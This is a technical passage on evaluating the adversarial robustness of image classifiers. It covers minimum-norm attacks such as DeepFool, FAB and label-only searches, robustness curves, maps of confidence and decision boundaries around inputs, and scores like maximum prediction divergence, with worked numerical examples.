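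In the circle example, FAB's first projection also lands at (2.5, 0) if we ignore a small deliberate overshoot. If FAB then moves a tenth of the way back to the original input, it reaches (2.35, 0), where the new linearisation places the boundary at x₁ = 2.03. This second iteration reduces the distance from 1.5 to 1.03.

FAB has no penalty constant to tune, but it requires more computation as the number of classes grows, because each iteration needs the gradient of the gap to every other class. Brooks and colleagues describe this as prohibitive for training on datasets with many classes, such as CIFAR-100. The version in AutoAttack limits the computation by targeting one class at a time.

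Neither FAB nor bisection helps when the search starts in the wrong linear region. In the earlier example with an added ReLU, DeepFool and FAB both move from (1, 0.5) to the boundary near (0.4, −0.3), at a distance of 1. The true input margin is only 0.40, in the opposite direction. If FAB starts from a random point where x₁ is above 1.1, it uses the steeper gradient there, and projecting the original input onto the linearised boundary gives the nearest boundary point, (1.39, 0.41).

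### Searches that use only the predicted label

Some searches use only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients or scores. They start from any point with a different decision from the input's, such as a test image from another class, and bisect the segment between that point and the input until they reach the boundary. They then look for a closer boundary point. The Boundary Attack tries random moves and keeps those that reduce the distance without restoring the original decision. HopSkipJump estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary by querying many small random perturbations of the boundary point and comparing those that get the original decision with those that don't. It then steps in that direction, away from the original class, and bisects again.

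Suppose such a search on the circle starts from (1, 3). Bisecting towards the input (1, 0) gives the boundary point (1, 1.73). Its distance from the input, 1.73, is a valid upper bound but 73 per cent too large. The outward normal at that point is (0.5, 0.87). A step of length 1 in that direction leads to (1.5, 2.6), and a second bisection towards the input gives a distance of 1.55. Further rounds bring the estimate closer to the true distance of 1.

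These searches work when gradients are missing or misleading, and dividing the logits by a temperature has no effect on them. Their weakness is that they need many queries, since each query returns only a label and an image has thousands of coordinates in which the boundary can tilt.

### Choosing an attack

The main options suit different purposes:

| Method | Best suited to | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
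| DeepFool with bisection | Quick estimates for many inputs, or repeated measurements during training | Stops at the first crossing it finds |
| Carlini and Wagner | A close check of a few inputs under ℓ2 | Thousands of iterations, and a constant to search for |
| FAB | ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ margins without a penalty constant | Expensive with many classes |
| Several newer attacks with restarts | The final measurement on a test set | Misleading if the gradients are |
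| Label-only search | Networks with missing or uninformative gradients | Many queries per input |

DeepFool needs particular care on robust networks. In the DDN paper's tests, its success rate was close to, but below, 100 per cent, and it seemed to do worse against adversarially trained networks.

A fair comparison of attacks has to limit their computation and score them at more than one perturbation budget. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 attack implementations, counting every forward and backward pass through the network as a query. For each image, they used the smallest distance found by any attack as the reference. They scored each attack by comparing the area under its curve of accuracy against perturbation budget with the area under the reference curve. A score of 1 means the attack matched the reference at every budget, though the reference distances may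 still be larger than the true minimum.

They also found that implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results, and identified five programming errors. Many implementations return the last point of the search even when an earlier one was closer to the input. An evaluator should therefore name the library as well as the attack, and record the smallest successful perturbation found at any point in the run.

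Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used the same scoring to build combinations of minimum-norm attacks. Their pool included DDN, FMN and APGD_min, a new version of APGD that shrinks its budget after a success and expands it after a failure. They chose the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on another 13, using 1,000 images for each. These were the results with 12,000 queries per image:

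| Norm | Networks where the combination matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | Networks where it did so at the usual budget | Mean accuracy at the usual budget, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The combinations are clearly stronger under ℓ2, while AutoAttack is slightly stronger at the single ℓ∞ budget that most papers report. The whole-curve comparison puts AutoAttack at a disadvantage, because it gives no distances and the researchers had to interpolate its curve from about ten budgets. AutoAttack also used fewer queries, at most 7,566 per image, although under ℓ2 a combination limited to 4,000 queries per image matched or beat it over the whole curve on 12 of the 13 networks.

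Under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the largest combinations use nearly three quarters of their queries on random restarts and runs aimed at particular classes. This suggests that extra computation is more useful for trying new starting points and targets than for taking more steps from the same start. The study does not rank DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack or FAB as separate methods, because its pool excludes them. Scionis and colleagues also warn that the pool does not faithfully test defences that obscure their gradients, because it contains only gradient-based attacks.

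### From margins to accuracy at every budget

Once an evaluator has a margin for every test input, accuracy under attack follows for all budgets at once:

accuracy under attack at ε = share of test inputs that are correct and have ρ(x) > ε.

Suppose a classifier gets nine of ten test inputs right, and those nine have ℓ∞ margins of 1, 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 20, in units of 1/255. The accuracy is 90 per cent with no attack, 70 per cent at a budget of 4/255, 50 per cent at 8/255 and 10 per cent at 16/255. The plot of accuracy against the budget is the robustness curve. Measured margins are upper bounds on the true margins, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one at every budget.

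Ngnawé and colleagues used this relationship to check their margins. They ran FAB without a distance limit on all 10,000 test images for 19 CIFAR-10 networks and 13 CIFAR-100 networks. They then compared the share of images that the network classified correctly with a margin above 8/255 to its accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. The mean absolute difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

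These differences are small compared with the gaps of 5.0 and 8.7 points in the previous section, which came from using a reduced attack. But the check covers only one budget and compares totals, so errors on individual images can cancel out. It is also not fully independent, because AutoAttack contains a version of FAB. Where their results differ for an image, the smaller successful perturbation is the better estimate.

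Robustness curves can also reveal changes in ranking. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 networks moved by at least five places. The ranking also changed with the norm. A network that Gowal and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations ranked first of the 20 over the whole ℓ∞ curve but 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2.

A partial measurement can sometimes settle a comparison early. Suppose a new network's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established network's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new curve, so Scionis and colleagues would reject the new network at that point. This settles the ranking only under their attacks, because the established network's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it below the new network's.

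### Why a mean margin can mislead

If misclassified inputs count as having a margin of zero, the area under the robustness curve equals the mean margin. In the example with ten inputs, both are 8.1/255. Scionis and colleagues rank networks by this area, divided by the area for a hypothetical network that has the largest measured margin on every image. Their ranking therefore does not require choosing a budget, but it has the weaknesses of a mean.

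Large margins on easy inputs can raise a classifier's mean margin without protecting its fragile inputs. Suppose two classifiers get all ten test inputs right. The first has a margin of 10/255 on every input, and the second has 15/255 on eight inputs and 1/255 on the other two. The second has the higher mean, 12.2/255 against 10/255, and also the higher median. But at a budget of either 2/255 or 8/255, the first classifier keeps all ten inputs and the second loses two.

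The robustness curve shows the problem as an early drop from 100 to 80 per cent. If there is room for only one number besides the accuracy, a low percentile of the margins is more informative than the mean. The 5th percentile is 10/255 for the first classifier and 1/255 for the second.

### How margins change during training

Mickisch and colleagues measured how the mean margin changes during training. They trained small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and ran DeepFool on 1,000 randomly chosen images after each epoch (a full pass through the training data). Their main results cover 40 epochs. They also mention CIFAR-10 in the abstract but leave those results to a later version.

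With standard training, the mean margin jumped after the first epoch and then declined, even while the test error was still falling. Margins on training and test images were about the same, so the decline does not look like ordinary overfitting.

Adversarial training, with half of each batch replaced by images perturbed by PGD, largely prevented the decline and kept the mean margin comparatively high. On MNIST, the mean ℓ2 margin was nearly twice as large as with standard training, although the PGD perturbations used the ℓ∞ norm. Part of this difference could be measurement error, since DeepFool may be weaker against adversarially trained networks. Mickisch and colleagues recommended checking the margins with other attacks or formal verification.

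Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones under both kinds of training. The mean unsigned distance over both groups can therefore change simply because the classifier gets more images right.

### Margins in different directions

The input margin is the distance to the decision boundary in the worst direction, and the boundary may be far away in most others. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the margin within chosen sets of directions by restricting DeepFool to them. This restricted margin can never be smaller than the full input margin, because the search has fewer perturbations to choose from.

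They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions, where the two classes differed along one direction and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers learned to classify the data perfectly. These were the median ℓ2 margins over 1,000 points:

| Directions allowed | Median margin |
|---|---|
| The direction that separates the classes | 2.50 |
| All 99 directions at right angles to it | 12.36 |
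| Three random directions | 27.90 |
| Three of the 99 noise directions | 102.0 |

The boundary was about 40 times farther away in the three noise directions than in the direction that separated the classes. The distances in three random directions were intermediate, because a random direction usually has a small component along the separating direction. An evaluator who samples only random directions would therefore greatly overestimate the input margin. Measuring many directions at once has other uses, which the next section covers.

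For real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split the input space by spatial frequency, from low frequencies, which describe broad shapes, to high frequencies, which describe fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were more even. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in the training images, the pattern of margins on MNIST and ImageNet largely reversed. The pattern therefore came mainly from the data rather than the network architecture.

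They then removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on the filtered images had large margins at high frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3 points lower. A network trained on the original images scored 27.45 per cent on filtered ones, because it had boundaries at the high frequencies that the filter removed.

Adversarial training increased margins most at high frequencies, even though the training perturbations on CIFAR-10 were concentrated at low frequencies. Adversarial training can therefore increase margins in directions that the training attack hardly used. The study allowed perturbed pixels to leave their valid range because its purpose was to map the boundary. An evaluation of what an attacker could do should enforce that range, which can only increase the margins or leave them unchanged.

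## Mapping confidence around an input

The input margin measures the distance to the decision boundary only in the direction where it is closest, whereas a confidence surface covers a whole plane through the input. The surface shows how quickly the classifier's confidence in the true class falls in different directions, where the decision changes, and what lies beyond that point. The result depends heavily on the choice of plane, and a badly chosen one can make a fragile classifier look robust.

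### Building the map

For an input x with true class t, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, plot the gap between the true class and its strongest rival:

L(x) = f_t(x) − max over k ≠ t of fₖ(x).

This is the logit margin measured from the true class, so the line where it is zero separates correct from incorrect decisions. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose an input x that the classifier gets right.
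2. Choose two directions, u and v. Scale u to length 1, subtract from v its component along u, which is (v · u)u, and scale the result to length 1. The two axes are now perpendicular and use the same unit.
3. Set up a grid of coordinates (i, j) centred on (0, 0), which is the input itself.
4. Compute L(x + i·u + j·v) at every grid point.
5. Draw the contour lines of L and mark the line where L = 0.

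The ReLU example from the first section has only two coordinates, so one map covers its whole input space. Its gap is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 20·max(0, x₁ − 1.1), and the input (1, 0.5) is at the centre of this coarse grid:

| | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 0.5 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 1.5 | x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 | 2.5 | −6 |
| x₂ = 1 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 | 0.5 | −8 |
| x₂ = 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | −1.5 | −10 |
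| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | −3.5 | −12 |
| x₂ = −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | −5.5 | −14 |

The gap falls gently towards the lower left and steeply towards the right. In the middle row it reaches zero at x₁ = 1.41, which is 0.41 from the input. The map shows this part of the boundary without using gradients. DeepFool and FAB miss it from the same starting point.

A CIFAR image has 3,072 coordinates, so a grid with five values for each would need 5³⁰⁷² evaluations of the network. Mapping a plane through the image is feasible because a grid of 101 by 101 points needs only 10,201. The grid spacing should be several times smaller than the input margin that an attack has already found. If the margin is 0.1 and the grid runs from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.1, the boundary is only one step from the centre and easy to overlook.

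Yu and colleagues map confidence along directions in which every entry is 1 or −1, so one step along either axis changes every pixel value by 1/255. For a CIFAR image, that step has an ℓ2 length of 0.22. Eight steps along both axes can change some pixel values by 16/255, so the corners of the map may exceed a per-pixel budget of 8/255 even though each axis stays within it.

Some grid points will have pixel values below 0 or above 1. Shading these points as invalid is better than clipping them back into range, because clipping moves them off the plane. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier methods that clip supposedly perpendicular perturbations. Across 100 MNIST images, no pair of perturbations remained exactly perpendicular after clipping.

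### Why plot the logit gap

Many published maps show the cross-entropy loss. Yu and colleagues prefer the logit gap because the loss has no contour that marks the decision boundary, and because it is nearly zero wherever the classifier is confident, which leaves large parts of the map blank.

With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−L)), which is 0.007 at a gap of L = 5 and 0.00005 at L = 10. These two values look the same on a colour scale that runs up to a loss of 10. With ten classes, the loss on the boundary ranges from ln 2 = 0.69, when two classes share all the probability, to ln 10 = 2.30, when all ten tie. A point with a loss of 1 may therefore be classified correctly or incorrectly.

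A map of softmax confidence has the same blank areas. The temperature affects the size of the logit gap but not the position of its zero contour. For comparing two networks, the distance from the centre to that contour is therefore more informative than how steep the surface looks.

Yu and colleagues showed why mapping the input space is useful by comparing two CIFAR-10 networks with the same design and about 90 per cent clean accuracy. Under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the ordinary network had zero accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 44.71 per cent. When the researchers varied the networks' weights and plotted the loss, the two surfaces looked similarly wide and flat. When they varied the input instead, the ordinary network had a narrow, steep-sided valley around the image and the robust one had a broad, shallow valley. Part of the difference in steepness could come from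 the scale of the logits, because the comparison used the loss.

### Cross-sections and projections

The procedure above produces a cross-section, so each point on the map is one input, and distances on the map are distances in the input space. A projection instead flattens inputs from all over the space onto a plane. Paiton and colleagues note that different inputs can then land on the same spot, that the projection distorts distances, and that a point on the plane does not identify the input it came from.

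Suppose an input lies at the origin of a three-dimensional space and the classifier's label changes where x₃ exceeds 0.5. A cross-section at x₃ = 0 correctly shows no boundary in that plane. A projection that drops x₃ maps (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to the same point, although the classifier labels them differently.

The literature does not use "projection" and "cross-section" consistently. Yu and colleagues call their maps projections, and Paiton and colleagues cite them as an example, but the maps are cross-sections because Yu and colleagues' formula evaluates the network at points x + i·α + j·β.

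### Random and adversarial directions

Yu and colleagues drew four maps around a CIFAR-10 image. One used only random directions. In the other three, the vertical axis was the sign of the gradient of an attack's objective: the cross-entropy loss for the true class, the same loss for the least likely class, or the logit gap that Carlini and Wagner's attack uses. On the random map, the zero contour was far from the image. On the three adversarial maps, the contour lines were tightly packed along the vertical axis, and the decision changed within one step of 1/255 per pixel value.

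A short calculation shows how large this difference can be. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance r from the input. Noise of length R in a random direction crosses it only if the part of the noise that points towards the boundary is longer than r. In d dimensions, this part is roughly normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation R/√d, so

probability of crossing ≈ Φ(−r√d / R),

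where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a CIFAR image with r = 0.5 and R = 5, the standard deviation is 0.09 and the boundary is 5.5 standard deviations away. The probability of crossing is about 1.5 in 100 million, even though the noise is ten times as long as the distance to the boundary and changes a typical pixel value by 23/255.

A random plane contains a full circle of directions, but this helps only a little in finding the boundary. The probability that the plane meets the boundary within a distance R of the input is (1 − r²/R²)^((d − 2)/2), which is about 2 in 10 million with the same numbers. A circular map of radius 5 with random axes would almost certainly show only correct classification, while a map with one axis pointing at the boundary would show the zero contour at a distance of 0.5.

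Real boundaries are curved, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the earlier result for linear classifiers to boundaries with limited curvature. They proved that random noise typically has to be about √d times as long as the input margin to change the decision. If an attacker can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to about √(d/m). For r = 0.5 and d = 3,072, the distance is about 28 in a random direction, 20 in a random plane and 2.8 in a random subspace of 100 dimensions. Their estimates closely matched measurements on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, particularly when m was not very small.

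Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They prove that noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R crosses a flat boundary with probability at most ½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2), or about 1 in 10 million in the CIFAR example. Testing with random noise is therefore very inefficient, because the number of samples needed to find one error grows exponentially with the dimension.

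Their experiments also show where the flat boundary stops being a good model. They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and a gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90 per cent of the test images. For each of these vulnerable images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to a fixed multiple of the attack's length, and recorded whether any of them caused an error:

| Maximum length of the noise, relative to the attack | Vulnerable test images with at least one error in 2,000 draws |
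|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

At ten times the attack's length, a flat boundary would produce errors on only about 0.003 per cent of the images. The attack may have overestimated the distance to the boundary, which could explain part of the discrepancy. If it overestimated every distance by 60 per cent, a flat boundary would produce errors on about 41 per cent of the images in the last row, but on practically none in the row above. Curved boundaries, or much larger measurement errors on some images, must also contribute.

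The calculation is therefore an idealisation, and its tiny probabilities should not be used as failure rates for real networks. Random noise was still a poor test, since even 2,000 draws per image at ten times the attack's length exposed fewer than half of the vulnerable images. On ImageNet, where the dimension is much higher, noise of that length exposed only 2.5 per cent of the vulnerable images for a ResNet-50.

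### Fifty adversarial directions at once

A map with one adversarial axis doesn't show whether the boundary is close in only one direction or in many. To investigate this, Paiton and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which their networks classified correctly. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, and repeated the comparison with a larger architecture, WideResNet-70-16.

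For each image, they searched for a short perturbation δ that changes the decision by minimising

1 / (cross-entropy loss at x + δ) + κ‖δ‖₂,

where the number κ sets the weight on the perturbation's length and a binary search chooses its value. The perturbed image had to be misclassified and to stay within the valid pixel range. After finding one perturbation, they searched for the next among directions perpendicular to all those already found. Without this condition, the search could return the same direction many times with slight variations. They stopped at 50 directions per image, which the search found for every one of the 100 images.

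A linear classifier with ten classes would have at most nine such directions, because its decision depends on only nine independent weight differences. Finding 50 means the boundary near these images bends or consists of many pieces.

The paper reports accuracy when the attacker can use only one of the directions, up to a given ℓ2 length. Dividing by the clean accuracy gives the number of the 100 images whose boundary lies farther away than that length:

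| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

For the ordinary network, all 100 images have a decision boundary within 0.5 in ten perpendicular directions. Adversarial training moves the boundary several times farther away, and the distance increases in the tenth direction as well as the first. The measurements clearly show this increase, although a phrase in the paper's abstract suggests that adversarial training reduces these distances.

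The 50 directions are only the axes of a subspace, and the boundary could be farther away between them. Paiton and colleagues therefore tested subspaces of increasing dimension, up to 50, drawing 100 random directions in each and using bisection to find the boundary along every one. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly but less than proportionally with the number of dimensions, mostly over the first few. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between the axes than along them, though this happened less with the adversarially trained network.

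These results count against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from thin spikes in the boundary. They are also compatible with the calculation for random noise. The search picked the 50 directions because the boundary is close in those directions. They span less than 2 per cent of the 3,072 dimensions, so a random direction in the full space lies almost entirely outside their subspace.

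The distances along the axes are upper bounds, as with any minimum-norm attack. The distances in random directions, by contrast, probably understate how far the boundary is in a typical direction of the subspace, because the researchers left out boundary points with invalid pixel values, and distant points are more likely to be invalid. This removed up to 60 per cent of the directions for the ordinary network and up to 40 per cent for the adversarially trained one.

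The restriction mattered even more on MNIST, where most pixels are already at or near black or white. For more than 95 per cent of the images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. The general pattern was the same and varied little across five training runs. On CIFAR-10, where the researchers trained each network once, the training method affected distance much more than the architecture did.

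### How curved the boundary is

Paiton and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary bends. Let F be the gap between the logits of the two classes that meet at a boundary point, H the matrix of its second derivatives and ∇F its gradient. In a direction s of length 1 along the boundary, the curvature is, apart from its sign,

s · Hs / ‖∇F‖₂.

For the circular boundary in the previous section, F = 4 − x₁² − x₂². The second derivative in any direction is −2 and the gradient on the circle has length 4, so the curvature has size 0.5, matching 1 divided by the radius of 2. Dividing the logits by a temperature scales H and ∇F equally, so this measure of curvature does not depend on the temperature, unlike the slope of a confidence surface.

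The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero except at the kinks, where they are undefined. For this experiment, the researchers therefore trained networks with a smooth activation function, which made little difference to accuracy. According to the main text, they measured curvature at 50 boundary points, but the appendix describes 50 images with ten adversarial directions each. Each point has 3,071 principal curvatures, which correspond to mutually perpendicular directions along the boundary.

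At every point, the boundary bent towards the input's side in some directions and away from it in others. It was more curved next to adversarial examples than at points between two test images of different classes. Adversarial training flattened it in both places. This flattening was large in the adversarial subspaces and much smaller in random ones, so maps with random axes can hide it too.

That helps to explain why earlier maps showed such straight boundaries. *Robustness of classifiers* includes cross-sections spanned by the smallest adversarial perturbation and one random direction, and their contours are almost straight except where the regions of three classes meet. The researchers took this to support their assumption of low curvature, but noted that the curvature in a plane is not the quantity their theorem restricts.

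The zero contour also does not show which class lies on the other side, so it helps to colour the map by predicted class. Paiton and colleagues found a wider mix of wrong classes around the images, within the adversarial subspaces, after adversarial training. This held for eight of the ten original classes with the ResNet-50 and six of the ten with the WideResNet.

### Beyond the boundary

An attack does not necessarily stop at the boundary, and a classifier may become just as confident on the wrong side as it was on the right one. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, tracked this along the path of a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 networks, with ten steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They measured how sharply the loss curves when the weights of the last layer change:

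relative sharpness = ‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_K(1 − p_K)],

where w stands for those weights, φ for the features that enter the layer and pₖ for the softmax probabilities. A low value means a flat loss surface.

Sharpness rose during the first steps of the attack, peaked where the predicted class changed, and then fell almost to zero while the loss remained high. The attack ended in a flat region where the network assigned high confidence to the wrong class. Walter and colleagues call this region the "Uncanny Valley" and found it in all the architectures they tested.

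The last factor in the formula explains the pattern. With two classes, it is 0.5 on the boundary and 0.013 at a confidence of 0.993, whichever class the network has chosen. Low sharpness therefore largely reflects high confidence, whether the prediction is right or wrong. A flat surface around a perturbed image is no reason to conclude that the prediction is right.

"Flat" here means that the loss has little curvature, though it can still have a slope. With two classes and a gap of −5, the loss rises by 0.993 for each unit that the gap falls. A map of softmax confidence would show a plateau in this region, while a map of the logit gap could still show a steep slope.

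Walter and colleagues describe the flat regions as large, but they measured sharpness along attack paths, not how far the regions extend in the input space. The maps by Yu and colleagues give some direct evidence, since they show broad areas of negative gap beyond the boundary in adversarial planes. A map should extend well past the zero contour, because a thin strip of errors looks the same as a wide region if the map stops there.

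### Steep directions that the data never used

The slope of a confidence surface at a single input can differ greatly between directions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a difference in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of constant-valued pixels between the original ones. In their main experiment, only one pixel in 25 came from the original image. The inserted pixels carried no information, but the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 90.47 to 95.63 per cent.

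The researchers then attacked the network on the enlarged images, letting the attack change the inserted pixels as well, and accuracy was zero. When they reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack, accuracy rose to 88.11 per cent for PGD and 86.25 per cent for AutoAttack. They concluded that the network had formed sharp boundaries along the inserted pixels. These pixels never varied during training, so training did not penalise a steep slope along them.

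The experiment supports the claim that the inserted pixels contributed to these particular attacks. It provides much less evidence about a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the ordinary network's accuracy under the same attacks was already between 0.01 and 0.11 per cent and could hardly fall further.

The recovered accuracies also do not show that the network is robust to changes in the original pixels. The attacks did not account for the reset, so their changes to the original pixels were optimised for an image in which the inserted pixels had changed too. BIM, a basic version of PGD that ran for only ten steps, left an accuracy of 60.02 per cent after the reset, well below the figure for AutoAttack. This suggests that the result depends on how effective an attack's changes to the original pixels happened to be. A proper test would attack only the original pixels.

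The recovery also depended on the layout. When the inserted rows and columns alternated with the original ones, clean accuracy was still 95.13 per cent, but accuracy after the reset was at most 0.08 per cent. The changes to the original pixels alone were then enough to fool the network.

Confidence can change gradually along a direction in which the training data never vary. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues filtered high frequencies out of their training images, margins at those frequencies were large. An evaluator therefore has to measure which directions are steep, because the data alone are not enough to predict them.

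### What a two-dimensional map cannot show

A two-dimensional map around a CIFAR image holds the other 3,070 dimensions fixed. If the nearest point on the zero contour has valid pixel values, its distance from the image is an upper bound on the input margin. The true nearest boundary point may lie off the map. A map without a zero contour shows only that the decision did not change at the grid points in that plane.

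If an attack succeeded, using its perturbation as one axis guarantees that the map contains at least one boundary point. If misleading gradients caused the attack to fail, its direction may be little better than a random one, and the map will make the classifier look robust for the same reason. In that case, a search that uses only the predicted label can supply the axis.

The shape of a contour can also be misleading. A boundary that looks straight on the map may curve sharply in other directions, and two regions of error that look separate may be joined outside the plane. Similarly, a plane that cuts a cylinder lengthwise shows two straight lines, although the same cylinder cut crosswise shows a circle.

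A map also describes only one input. Published examples are often chosen because they look striking, and a few of them are weak evidence about a whole test set. An evaluator who has already measured the input margins can choose more fairly by mapping inputs at fixed percentiles of the margin, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th, and using the same inputs, axis lengths and method of choosing directions for every classifier.

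## Reducing a confidence map to one score

A confidence map covers one plane around one input, so comparing two classifiers on a whole test set would mean comparing thousands of maps. Researchers have therefore tried to summarize the maps in a single number. Maximum prediction divergence measures how far the class probabilities can move within a perturbation budget. Boundary thickness measures the width of the zone of uncertain predictions next to the decision boundary, and adversarial hypervolume measures how much confidence remains as the budget grows. Each score can rank a less robust classifier above a more robust one.

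### Maximum prediction divergence

The surface around an input tends to be flat for a robust network and steep for an ordinary one. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, turned this observation into a score based on the largest change in the class probabilities that a perturbation can cause:

ψ(x) = 1 / [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(P(x), P(x + δ))].

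D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(P, Q) = P₁ ln(P₁/Q₁) + … + P_K ln(P_K/Q_K).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. Because ψ is the reciprocal of the largest divergence, a higher ψ means more stable predictions.

The probabilities P do not come from the softmax. Yu and colleagues wanted a score that stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant, so they divide each logit by the largest absolute logit, add 1, and divide by the total:

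Pₖ = Fₖ / (F₁ + … + F_K), where Fₖ = fₖ / max|fⱼ| + 1.

The calculation for one input resembles a PGD attack:

1. Compute P(x) for the unperturbed input.
2. Start from a random point within the budget. The divergence is at its minimum at x itself, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction.
3. Follow the gradient of the divergence upwards, projecting back into the budget after each step.
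4. Take the reciprocal of the largest divergence found.

A classifier's score is the average over the inputs. If the search misses the largest divergence, the score is too high, just as a weak attack makes accuracy under attack too high.

Each input takes about as much computation as a PGD attack with the same number of steps. With batches of 1,000 inputs, the score varied by less than 10 per cent on MNIST and less than 5 per cent on CIFAR-10. Measuring accuracy needs no more images than this, though Yu and colleagues count the small batch size as an advantage over measuring accuracy on the whole test set. For an accuracy of 39.6 per cent, an estimate from 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, or about 4 per cent of its value.

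### Evidence for the divergence score

The best evidence for the score comes from defences that defeat one kind of attack. These are the CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, where both attacks ran for 30 steps:

| Defence | Accuracy, PGD on cross-entropy | Accuracy, attack on the logit gap | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0% | 58.3 |
| Defensive distillation | 72.3% | 0.0% | 60.5 |
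| Gradient inhibition | 79.7% | 0.1% | 70.0 |
| Adversarial training | 39.6% | 38.7% | 182.6 |

Defensive distillation and gradient inhibition rank above adversarial training under PGD on the cross-entropy loss because they make the gradient of that loss vanish, but neither protects the network. The divergence search can still make progress because it uses neither the softmax nor the cross-entropy loss, which together cause most of the problem. An attack on the logit gap also avoids both, and it too shows that the two defences fail. The experiment is therefore a good argument against relying on one loss, but it does not show that ψ is better than accuracy under a suitable attack.

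Within each of three CIFAR-10 architectures, ψ and accuracy under attack gave the same ranking of no defence, an input-gradient penalty, and adversarial training. This agreement did not hold across architectures. An adversarially trained ConvNet had a ψ of 182.6 and 39.6 per cent accuracy under PGD, while a ResNet-18 had a lower ψ (162.7) but higher accuracy (44.3 per cent). This undermines the paper's claim that the score evaluates different architectures uniformly.

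The paper also reports different ResNet-18 scores in another table, with 193.0 instead of 162.7 for the adversarially trained network and 110.9 instead of 67.9 for the undefended one. The ConvNet scores are the same in both tables.

Scores from different data sets are not comparable. On ImageNet, Yu and colleagues report about 170,000 for an undefended network and 230,000 for an adversarially trained one. With 1,000 classes, the normalisation gives each class a small share of the probability, so a change in the top few logits produces a very small divergence.

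### When a harmless change lowers the score

The divergence measures any change in the probabilities, including changes that make an error less likely. In the three-class example from the first section, the logits are 3x₁ + 4x₂, 0 and −9x₁ + 4x₂ + 6. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, all of these points are available to the search:

| Point | Logits | Normalised probabilities | Divergence from the input |
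|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), the input | 5, 0, −1 | 0.53, 0.26, 0.21 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5), on the boundary with class 3 | 3.5, 0, 3.5 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.08 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 6.5, 0, −5.5 | 0.63, 0.32, 0.05 | 0.16 |
| (1.4, 0.2) | 5, 0, −5.8 | 0.65, 0.35, 0 | Infinite |

Moving to (1.5, 0.5) strengthens the prediction of class 1, yet the divergence there is twice as large as on the decision boundary. At (1.4, 0.2) the logit margin is 5, the same as at the input. But class 3's logit is now negative and has the largest absolute value, so its normalised probability is zero. This makes the divergence infinite and ψ zero, although the decision has not changed. The published formula has no safeguard against this.

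With ordinary softmax probabilities, the divergence would be 0.67 at the boundary point and 0.02 at (1.5, 0.5), which is the more sensible order. But the softmax version depends on the scale of the logits. The normalised version has a similar weakness, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the score without changing any decision.

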